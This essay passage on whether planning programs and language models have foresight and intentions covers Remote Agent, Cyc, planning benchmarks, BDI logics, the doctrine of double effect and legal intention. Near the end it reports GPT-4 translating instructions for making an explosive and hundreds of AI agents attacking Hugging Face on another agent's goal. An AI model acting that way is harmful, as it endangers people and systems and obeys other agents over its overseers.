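| A thruster valve sticks shut | Change to a control mode that doesn't need the valve |

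The new plan for the camera was more than a stored reaction. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the mission, explains that a camera that stays on affects how much power is available for everything else. For the thruster, Livingstone could infer from the spacecraft's drift that one of two valves had stuck, but not which one. Green's theorem prover had trouble with this sort of uncertainty because the two possibilities it faced called for different actions. Here a single change of control mode dealt with both.

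The planner had scheduled the scripts that caused these failures. Its model included the scripts only as activities to fit into the timetable, with no information about their effects, so the planner did not predict the failures. The courier robot lets out the cat in much the same way.

The worst problem, which nobody had simulated, came on the second morning, when the engine kept running after Remote Agent should have stopped it. Two parts of the program that carried out the plan were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other. The deadlock depended on a coincidence of timing that had not occurred in thousands of runs on the ground, according to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999). The team halted the experiment with about 70 per cent of its objectives met, prepared a six-hour test overnight, and achieved the rest on 21 May. They also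 wrote a fix for the deadlock, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough.

Remote Agent's planner had a partial model of Remote Agent itself. The model included the fact that planning takes time, for example, and the planner set aside time for its next session. But the model contained nothing about the program getting stuck, so the planner couldn't have foreseen the deadlock however long it searched.

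During the second test, a message about the engine got lost, so Remote Agent's record of the engine's state was wrong, though the error turned out to be harmless. Anyone who thinks the program had beliefs would call that record a false belief, like the courier's belief about where the parcel is after a colleague has taken it home.

Other weaknesses had appeared before the flight. The engineers had tested the planner assuming that the spacecraft would need at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took more than an hour. In a later round of tests, they worked out by hand when the shape of the plan would change, and tried 88 of the 172,800 possible starting times. They estimated that for about 0.5 per cent of all starting times, or roughly 860, the planner would fail to find a plan in time. About 45 per cent of the problem reports on the planner concerned its model of the spacecraft, and fewer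 than 10 per cent concerned the general reasoning program. Bernard and colleagues add that nobody yet had a method for describing how the system would behave in new situations.

The experiment is good evidence that a fixed model can support useful plans on a real machine, including plans for faults that arise partway through. But the engineers had modelled all the simulated faults, so the successes are little evidence of how the system would handle faults they had not modelled.

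### Cyc

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write down in formal logic the things people know but seldom say, such as that nobody can be in two places at once. In the mid-1980s he estimated that this would take about 250,000 rules. Four decades later, Cyc contained tens of millions of statements by its makers' count. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later one includes simple facts as well as rules, but the task clearly turned out to be much larger than he had expected.

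Suppose the courier could use Cyc. Its engineer enters the fact that there is a cat in the storeroom, but no rule about cats and doors. Cyc already has rules that other people wrote, saying that animals move on their own and that things can pass through an open doorway, so the program can deduce that the cat may get out.

This looks like open-world foresight to the engineer because the warning concerns something she never considered. For the people who wrote Cyc's axioms, it is still lookahead, because the conclusion follows from those axioms. Adding more axioms doesn't turn lookahead into open-world foresight, but it does make it less likely that the world will contain something the axioms leave out. How much less likely is an empirical question that can't be settled by counting axioms. The program also has to find the few relevant statements among tens of millions.

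Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue for Cyc in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, pointing out that symbolic systems usually gain speed by using a simpler logic. A knowledge graph, for instance, can store basic facts, such as that the parcel is in the storeroom, but has trouble with more complicated ones, such as that the customer doubts whether the courier believes this. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc handles such sentences in real time. They also stress that a person can inspect every step of its reasoning and trace each piece of knowledge to its source, so even a long argument can be trustworthy.

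They think any trustworthy general AI will have to combine language models with more formal methods, so even Cyc's founder did not expect axioms and deduction to be enough.

*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), whose own approach is also based on explicit reasoning, describes Cyc's reception outside the company as lukewarm and suggests that this may be because the system is closed. That reception doesn't show that Cyc fails to anticipate things, but the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check how often it succeeds, which a test of open-world foresight would have to measure. Cyc shows that people can write down a great deal of common sense and that a program can reason from it, but it has not shown that the gaps in that knowledge ever become rare.

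### Planners and language models on the same problems

Researchers have tested whether language models can do what classical planners do by giving both the same formal problems, with action descriptions much like the courier's. A separate program checked whether each proposed plan worked.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) called the planning performance of the language models GPT-3 and BLOOM "dismal". The same research group created PlanBench, a benchmark whose best-known problems are small block-stacking tasks, with no more than five blocks in the standard set. By 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved nearly all of the ordinary block problems but only about half of those in which the researchers had disguised the names. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

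Disguising the names in a planning problem tests whether a model is working from the rules or from what the words suggest. A classical planner would not be affected. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which "on" becomes "pred7" and "stack" becomes "act3", and the model is not told about the change.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set much harder problems in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (2025). They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains, so that the language models were unlikely to have seen the answers. The block problems had 5 to 477 blocks, and the lift problems had up to 470 passengers. The longest plan found by LAMA, a classical planner, had 1,438 steps. LAMA ran on one processor core for up to half an hour per problem, while each language model had one attempt and could not use other software. A revised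 version with 2026 models added Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and a stronger planner, Scorpion Maidu.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | Renaming makes no difference |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

The best language model solved 68 per cent of the ordinary problems, slightly more than the best planner's 65 per cent, and fell just behind the planner when the names were scrambled so that they gave no clues. With one attempt per problem, differences this small may be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more block problems with scrambled names (28) than with ordinary ones (21).

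Results also differed widely between domains. GPT-5 solved all 45 problems about a worker who collects spanners on the way to a gate, while LAMA solved 15. On problems about coordinating planetary rovers, LAMA solved 34 and GPT-5 only 14. LAMA's trouble with the spanners probably comes from its heuristic, which ignores that actions can make facts false. The worker can't go back for a spanner he has left behind, but the heuristic treats him as still being everywhere he has been. The courier's heuristic made a similar error by assuming that every door was open, but the error did no harm.

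*EvoPlan* (2026) reports tests in which language models that had to produce plans directly solved none of the problems with scrambled names. The EvoPlan system, which combines a language model with a symbolic description of the actions, solved 74 per cent of one renamed set and 79 per cent of another, using the open-weight model Qwen3-32B.

Any plan that a planner such as LAMA returns is correct according to the action descriptions, and LAMA returned nothing for the problems it didn't solve. A language model may return a faulty plan that looks correct, which is why the researchers needed a checker. Language models also use far more computing power. LAMA ran in 8 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek R1 needs an estimated 1,000 or more.

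Sensitivity to names can be an advantage outside these tests, but it is a weakness in them because the formal description contains everything that matters. If "cat" and "door" were renamed "k4" and "k9", a language model would have no reason to warn the engineer about the cat unless somebody supplied a rule.

### What a solved problem shows

When LAMA solves a problem, we know from its program that it looked ahead. A language model's answer is less direct evidence of foresight. Some of the models produced valid plans of more than 500 steps, and since one wrong step can ruin a plan, they must have kept some track of what each action changed. But many block problems can be solved by putting every block on the table and then building each tower from the bottom up. A system that uses this method has to know which blocks are free to move, but it does not have to compare possible futures.

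A score also cannot show that a system believes or intends anything. GPT-5 and LAMA scored within one problem of each other, although GPT-5 had learned from an enormous amount of text and LAMA had learned nothing. Someone who thinks agency requires learning will treat them differently, and their similar scores are no reason to change that view. The tests also contained only descriptions of blocks, passengers and spanners, not the objects themselves. LAMA solves the same 204 problems when every name is a random string, so its success cannot depend on whether "block" means anything to it.

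## Whether a deductive system can intend one effect and merely foresee another

The courier robot's planner predicts that opening the door will make room A cold, but the robot's only goal is to have the parcel in that room. A person on the same errand would foresee the cold without intending it. If a deductive system can't distinguish effects it intends from effects it merely foresees, its "intentions" are only predictions. The open door and the cold are both on the action's add list (the facts the action makes true), so any difference must lie in how the program uses them.

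### What an intention does in a plan

In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman identifies intentions by three roles they play in planning. An agent who intends to do something has to work out how to do it, rules out options that conflict with it, and guides her efforts towards it, so that she notices when they are failing and tries again. In Bridewell's example, someone who intends to walk to the bakery can buy only what she can comfortably carry, and can already plan on a sandwich for the next day.

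Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* retells Bratman's illustration of the roles, in which two pilots want to weaken the enemy by dropping bombs. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because killing the children will terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant and knows that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door.

Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for instance by finding out when the school is full, but Strategic Bomber does not. Suppose each then considers a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. Terror Bomber has to reject it because it would spoil his plan, but Strategic Bomber can order it. If the children move to another building while the planes are in the air, only Terror Bomber will change course.

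The same questions separate the two effects of opening the courier's door.

| Role of an intention | "Door open" | "Room A is cold" |
|---|---|---|
| Sets a problem about means | Yes: if its hand is full, the robot plans to put the parcel down first | No: the planner never looks for a way to cool the room |
| Rules out conflicting options | Yes: the planner rejects a plan that shuts the door before the robot goes through | No: the planner would accept a plan that also switched on a heater |
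| Guides effort | Yes: if a draught shuts the door too early, the robot opens it again | No: if the room stays warm, the robot carries on |

In *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Di Nucci objects that the pilots in Bratman's story may differ in their circumstances and psychology, which might explain why people judge them differently. He is questioning the moral difference between the bombers. The courier comparison avoids the problem about circumstances because both effects belong to one plan in one machine, but for the same reason it can't show that the difference between intending and foreseeing matters morally.

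### The BDI architecture

The original courier plays the second role only within a single plan. It has no earlier commitments that could rule out a new errand. The BDI architecture, with its separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions, adds them. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) describes a typical BDI agent as choosing a plan from a library in the light of its beliefs, placing it in the intention store and carrying it out. A simple control loop looks like this:

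1. Read the sensors and update the beliefs.
2. Find the goals that are still unmet, and the plans in the library that suit the current beliefs.
3. Discard plans that conflict with existing intentions, choose one of the rest, and store it as an intention.
4. Carry out the next step of an intention. If that step is a subgoal, such as getting the door open, look for a plan that achieves it.
5. Remove intentions that the robot has achieved or can no longer achieve, and return to the first step.

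Suppose a BDI courier intends to fetch a parcel at three o'clock, and at noon someone asks it to spend the afternoon at its charger. The request conflicts with a stored intention, so the program discards it without comparing the merits of the two. This saves computing time and lets a colleague rely on the parcel arriving.

The original courier derived that it should put the parcel down to open the door, whereas a BDI courier that only selects from its library can do this only if somebody has written a suitable plan or subplan. The BDI courier's commitments last longer, but it is less able to form new plans. An engineer could combine the two designs by letting the planner add plans to the library.

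### A goal that persists

Logicians have tried to define the commitment more exactly. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that they still haven't agreed on a definition, and that a standard textbook calls the attempt "the road to hell". The best-known early definition comes from Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*. They start with a persistent goal:

P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

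LATER p means that p is false now but will be true later, and □¬p means that p will never be true. So agent x has p as a persistent goal if x has the goal that p will come true, believes that p isn't true yet, and won't drop the goal before coming to believe either that p is true or that it never will be.

An agent intends an action if it has the persistent goal of having done the action after believing it was about to do so. Requiring this belief excludes accidents. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him gets so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man has achieved his goal, but he did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian.

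The courier's goal, "parcel in A", is a persistent goal because the robot pursues it until the parcel arrives or the planner shows that no plan exists. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call this sort of agent "fanatically committed". If the customer cancels the order, a fanatical courier delivers the parcel anyway. The engineer can avoid this by making the goal depend on a condition, such as the customer still wanting the parcel.

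### How the robot ends up wanting the cold

These logics describe beliefs and goals with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might go. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, the agent chooses some of those worlds, and its goals are whatever is true in all the worlds it has chosen. This has an unwelcome consequence:

If GOAL(p) and BEL(p → q), then GOAL(q).

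The courier robot believes that an open door always makes room A cold, so room A gets cold in every world the robot considers possible in which the door opens. Its chosen worlds are all among these, so the robot has the cold as a goal. By the same reasoning, anyone who has a tooth filled and expects it to hurt has the goal of being in pain.

Cohen and Levesque reply that such a goal need not persist. If the agent stops believing that p leads to q, it can keep p as a goal and drop q. The courier never revises its rule about doors and cold, so it can't lose the goal of a cold room this way. But if it finds that somebody has nailed the door shut, it will give up on opening the door and drop the goal of a cold room too, even though the room could still get cold in some other way. So the cold is not a persistent goal, and the courier does not intend it. The cold is still a goal in the weaker sense,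 however, which is strange because the courier never does anything for the sake of the cold.

Rao and Georgeff block the inference earlier. They give the agent separate sets of worlds for its beliefs, goals and intentions. For every world the agent believes possible, there must be a goal world that forms part of it, containing some of the same possible futures. But there can also be goal worlds that don't belong to any world the agent believes possible. The same relation holds between goals and intentions. For the courier, the simplest arrangement would be:

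| World | Door will be open | Room A will be cold |
|---|---|---|
| The only world the robot believes possible | Yes | Yes |
| Goal world 1, part of the believed world | Yes | Yes |
| Goal world 2, not part of it | Yes | No |

An open door is one of the robot's goals but a cold room is not, because the door is open in both goal worlds and the room is cold in only one. If the intention worlds follow the same pattern, the robot intends to open the door and merely believes that the room will get cold.

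This proves that a logic can distinguish intended effects from merely foreseen ones without contradiction. It doesn't explain the distinction, because the rules don't require a goal world in which room A is warm. Without that world, the robot would count as wanting the room to be cold. The planner explains the difference, since its plan uses "door open" as a precondition and never uses "room A is cold".

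An agent that has a goal in such a logic still has every logically equivalent goal. The same is true in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, although its goal operator is deliberately weak enough that an agent doesn't want every consequence of what it wants. In *Hyperintensional Intention*, Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) argue that an agent can intend something without intending everything logically equivalent to it. They describe a patient who will certainly lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50 per cent chance of losing them with it. He intends to save his teeth with a probability of 50 per cent, but he does not intend to lose them with the same probability, although he knows that the two descriptions are equivalent.

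On their account, an intention answers the question of what to do. The patient can control whether he gets a chance of keeping his teeth, but not the risk that remains. They therefore make intentions depend on the agent's decision problem and its subject matter, as well as on what is true in which worlds.

Suppose room A is cold exactly when the door is open. The two sentences are then true in the same worlds among those the courier considers possible, but it stores them as different strings, and only "door open" is a precondition for going to room B. Khaitovich and Özgün criticise purely syntactic solutions that allow arbitrary restrictions on what follows from an intention. The planner's restriction follows the steps by which the courier expects to reach its goal, so it isn't arbitrary.

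### A program that applies the doctrine of double effect

Many philosophers think the difference between intending and foreseeing harm can make an action permissible or impermissible. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote this principle in a form that a theorem prover could check. In their version, an action with good and bad effects is permissible if:

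1. the action is not forbidden in itself;
2. its net benefit exceeds some positive threshold;
3. the agent intends only good effects, and none of the bad ones;
4. the bad effects are not a means to the good ones;
5. the agent would rather not be in a situation that requires the action.

The paper formalises the first four conditions but leaves out the last because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different.

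The program was tested on two versions of the trolley problem. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one version, the agent can switch the trolley to another track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing one person in front of it, killing that person. The program counted each death as −1 and required a net benefit of more than 0.5, and both actions met that condition.

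The program tests whether a bad effect is a means by deleting every sentence that mentions the people or things involved in that effect and checking whether the good effect still follows. Switching the trolley still saves the two people if the person on the side track is removed, but nothing stops the trolley if there is no one to push. The prover therefore found that switching satisfied all four conditions, while pushing failed only the condition about means.

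The prover found no proof of a bad intention in either case, including any intention to kill the person whom the agent pushes. The researchers had entered the premise that the agent ought to save the two people, and the prover derived from it an intention that neither of them die. On Bratman's account, though, people intend their means as well as their ends, so the pusher intends at least that the pushed person's body stop the trolley. The program's condition about means therefore covers part of what Bratman counts as intention.

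Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also sketch a test for planners like the courier's. One effect is a means to another if it is a precondition of some action in the plan and a later action adds the other effect. "Door open" is a precondition of going to room B, and the robot later adds "parcel in A" by putting the parcel down, so "door open" is a means to "parcel in A". "Room A is cold" isn't a precondition of any action, so it is a side effect.

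Applied literally, the test makes mistakes elsewhere in the same plan. "Robot holds parcel" is a precondition only of putting the parcel down, which is also the action that adds "parcel in A". No later action adds "parcel in A", so under the test, holding the parcel is not a means to delivering it. The test also classifies the open door as a means to "hand empty", because the last step adds that effect, although the robot's hand was empty at the start. A better test would trace which effects the plan needs, as the courier's backward search does.

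### Asking what the robot would do otherwise

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) takes another approach, defining intention by what would make the agent choose differently. An agent intends to affect something if, were that thing guaranteed to turn out as it would under her chosen action, some other action would be at least as good. The definition uses the smallest set of effects that meets this condition, which excludes irrelevant side effects. The agent intends the best of the results she thinks possible.

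Their verdicts depend on how the modeler describes the situation. Suppose the side track loops back, so that five people survive only because the trolley hits one man. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. If it has one variable for both, the agent intends his death. The courier robot's engineer faces the same choice. If she had written a single fact, "cold open doorway", instead of two, the robot would need that fact to reach the storeroom, and no test could show that it intended only the opening.

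Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, find a different fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Suppose a program recommends videos to keep a user watching. It does best when the user falls asleep with the app on, but it can't cause this. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends the user to watch only when she is asleep, because that is the best possible result. Ward and colleagues instead define intention for a particular outcome in particular circumstances. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. On this definition, agents can intend only what they believe they can influence.

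To apply this to the courier, suppose a delivery earns 10 points and each step subtracts 1. The five-step plan then scores 5. The table shows what happens to the best alternative when something guarantees one of the plan's effects without the robot opening the door.

| Guaranteed effect | Best alternative | Value | Does the robot intend the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel in A | Stay still | 10 | Yes |
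| Door open | Carry out the other four steps | 6 | Yes |
| Room A is cold | Stay still | 0 | No |

The planner has no purposes, but it behaves as if it did. It stops if the parcel is already in room A and leaves out the first step if the door is already open. If the room is already cold, its plan doesn't change.

Ward and colleagues also use such changes to infer intentions from behaviour alone. They discuss a video-game program that had learned to run to the end of each level, where there was always a coin. When researchers put the coin in front of it instead, the program still ran to the end, so it had not intended to collect the coin. But this method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. A naive reading of the test is that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, but the added sentence may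 have made the request look more dangerous.

By this behavioural standard, the robot that follows a handwritten table has the same intentions as the planner, because it also stops when the parcel has arrived and goes straight through an open door. Ward and colleagues accept that the behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems. The planner has a stronger claim to intentions under their other definition, which uses the agent's own model of the world, because the table robot has no model in which to compare alternatives.

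### Whether a stored intention is an intention

A critic can accept these distinctions and still object that representing an intention is not the same as having one. A novelist's notes may record that a character intends to poison her husband, although no one actually has that intention. Similarly, calling part of a program the "intention store" doesn't show that the program intends anything. Bridewell complains that BDI programs have "intentions" only in a narrow technical sense, and cites experiments in which people expected an intentional action to involve skill and an awareness of carrying out the intention. For example, people hesitate to say that a beginner who hits the bullseye once did so intentionally, even if she intended to.

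Functionalists reply that the novelist's notes don't do anything. If an engineer renamed the courier's intention store "K7", its contents would still make the robot work out means, rule out conflicting errands and keep trying. On their view, a state that plays all of Bratman's roles is an intention, whatever its name. They can also treat Bridewell's complaint as a list of improvements to make. The BDI courier already has some skill with doors, and it could report which intention it was carrying out.

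The reply is a good answer to the charge that the intention is only a label. It gives the critic something definite to check, and by that standard the BDI courier comes much closer to having intentions than the original courier does. But Bratman described what intentions do in people whose thoughts are already about things. His roles don't explain how "door open" comes to be about a door, so a critic can grant that the robot's symbols play these roles and still hold that their meaning is only derived. Baker would add that nothing in the roles requires the robot to think of itself as "I". The functionalist therefore also needs an account of meaning, and must either reject Baker's requirement or show that a symbol for the robot itself can meet it.

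### Intention in law and the designer's responsibility

Criminal lawyers distinguish direct intention, where a person aims at a result, from oblique or indirect intention, where she doesn't aim at it but knows that it is virtually certain. The leading English case is *R v Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his baby son, who hit a hard surface and died. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intention if Woollin had realised there was a substantial risk of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this was too broad. If a defendant did not aim to kill or seriously injure anyone, a jury may find that he intended to only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and he realised this. The Lords replaced Woollin's murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

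Ward and colleagues' definition covers only direct intention. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car by their definition, though a jury applying the *Woollin* test could find that he does.

Separating aims from side effects would not necessarily excuse the courier, even if the law treated it as a person. Suppose a patient in room A will die if the room gets cold, and the engineer has included the death in the add list for opening the door. A planner that runs its plan forward computes that the death is certain, but opens the door anyway because its goal concerns only the parcel. One that searches only backward never computes the death, so only the engineer foresaw it.

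In either case, the structure of the program does not excuse her. She wrote the goal, knew about the side effect, and could have told the planner to reject any plan that included it. Criminal responsibility also normally requires a defendant who can understand a prohibition and answer for breaking it, and the courier robot's goal, plan and list of side effects do not give it that ability. Even if the robot had intentions, that would not remove her responsibility, because two parties can be responsible for the same harm. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward's idea to the design itself, and counts an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture.

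People can also be to blame for what they didn't intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure how blameworthy an action a is for an outcome, compared with an alternative a′, without mentioning intention:

blame = δ × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] ÷ N

Here δ is how much more likely the outcome is with a than with a′, and c is the cost of an action. N must exceed the highest cost, and it determines how much a difference in cost can reduce blame. Suppose the courier's design has a 30 per cent chance of harming the patient, and a version that checks for patients has a 10 per cent chance but costs 20 units more. If N is 100, the engineer's blame for choosing the cheaper design is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The probabilities can be those she should have known rather than those she believed, so she can't escape blame by failing to find out what the cold would do.

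Responsibility is harder to trace when no person chose the particular goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) rejects the claim that a program's goal belongs solely to its operator. It cites an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after another AI agent supplied the goal. The incident is a good reason not to infer an operator's intentions from every goal a program pursues, but it doesn't show that the people who built and deployed the agents had no responsibility for the attack. Some months earlier, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) noted that no software agent yet set its own goals without an overall goal from its developers.

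In *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, Boer and Sileno discuss the fear that autonomous systems will create a "responsibility gap". They argue that the architecture of such a system also distributes powers, duties and chances to challenge a decision. The courier's engineer distributes these when she decides whether the robot must ask before it opens the door, who can see the predicted side effects, and who can stop the robot.
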